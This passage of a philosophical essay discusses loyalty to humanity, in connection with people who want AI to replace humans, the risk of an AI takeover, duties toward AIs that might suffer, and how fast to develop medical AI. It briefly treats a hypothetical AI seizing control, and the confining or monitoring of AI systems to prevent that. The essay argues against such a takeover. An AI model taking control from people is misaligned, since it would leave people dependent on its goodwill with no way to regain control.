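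Some people go further than Hanson and want AI to replace us. At a September 2025 symposium in New York on how to create a "Worthy Successor", the organizer, Dan Faggella, told a dissenting speaker that most people in the room disagreed with him, as Vox reported in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that such ideas appeal to people who build AI because the ideas resolve an uncomfortable tension and make the builders heroes. That may explain why the ideas spread, but it doesn't show they are false. A more direct objection is that people who think AI would be a worthier successor have no right to make that choice for everyone else, just as a father who thinks an AI would be a worthier heir than his son may leave it only his own house.

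### Takeovers, suffering AIs and medicine

Loyalty to humanity gives people a reason to prevent an AI takeover, whichever of its three objects they care about most. Even a kind AI that took control would leave people and their descendants dependent on its goodwill, and they couldn't regain control if that goodwill ended. A peaceful replacement that everyone freely chose is harder to object to. Loyalty could justify refusing to take part, but it is doubtful that it could justify forcing others to have children for humanity's sake.

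This loyalty doesn't settle how to treat AIs that can suffer. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) sets out an argument that we owe it to any being that can suffer to reduce its suffering where we can. The paper leaves open whether destroying a conscious AI would be like killing an animal, and whether people may confine or monitor such systems. Those measures might prevent a takeover. If partiality to humanity is only strong enough to break ties, it can't excuse cruelty to AIs, though people could still defend themselves against a dangerous one. The easiest way to avoid the conflict is not to build AIs that might suffer until researchers understand them better.

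Loyalty to humanity also doesn't settle how fast to develop medical AI. Pugh and his co-authors think longer lives are compatible with such loyalty, because ageing destroys abilities that people value. But a woman's father might die during a ten-year delay in curing Alzheimer's disease, even though humanity would survive it. On their view, his claim as a person outweighs a mere wish to keep human life as it is. It doesn't outweigh the claims of everyone an AI takeover might kill, who are also persons.
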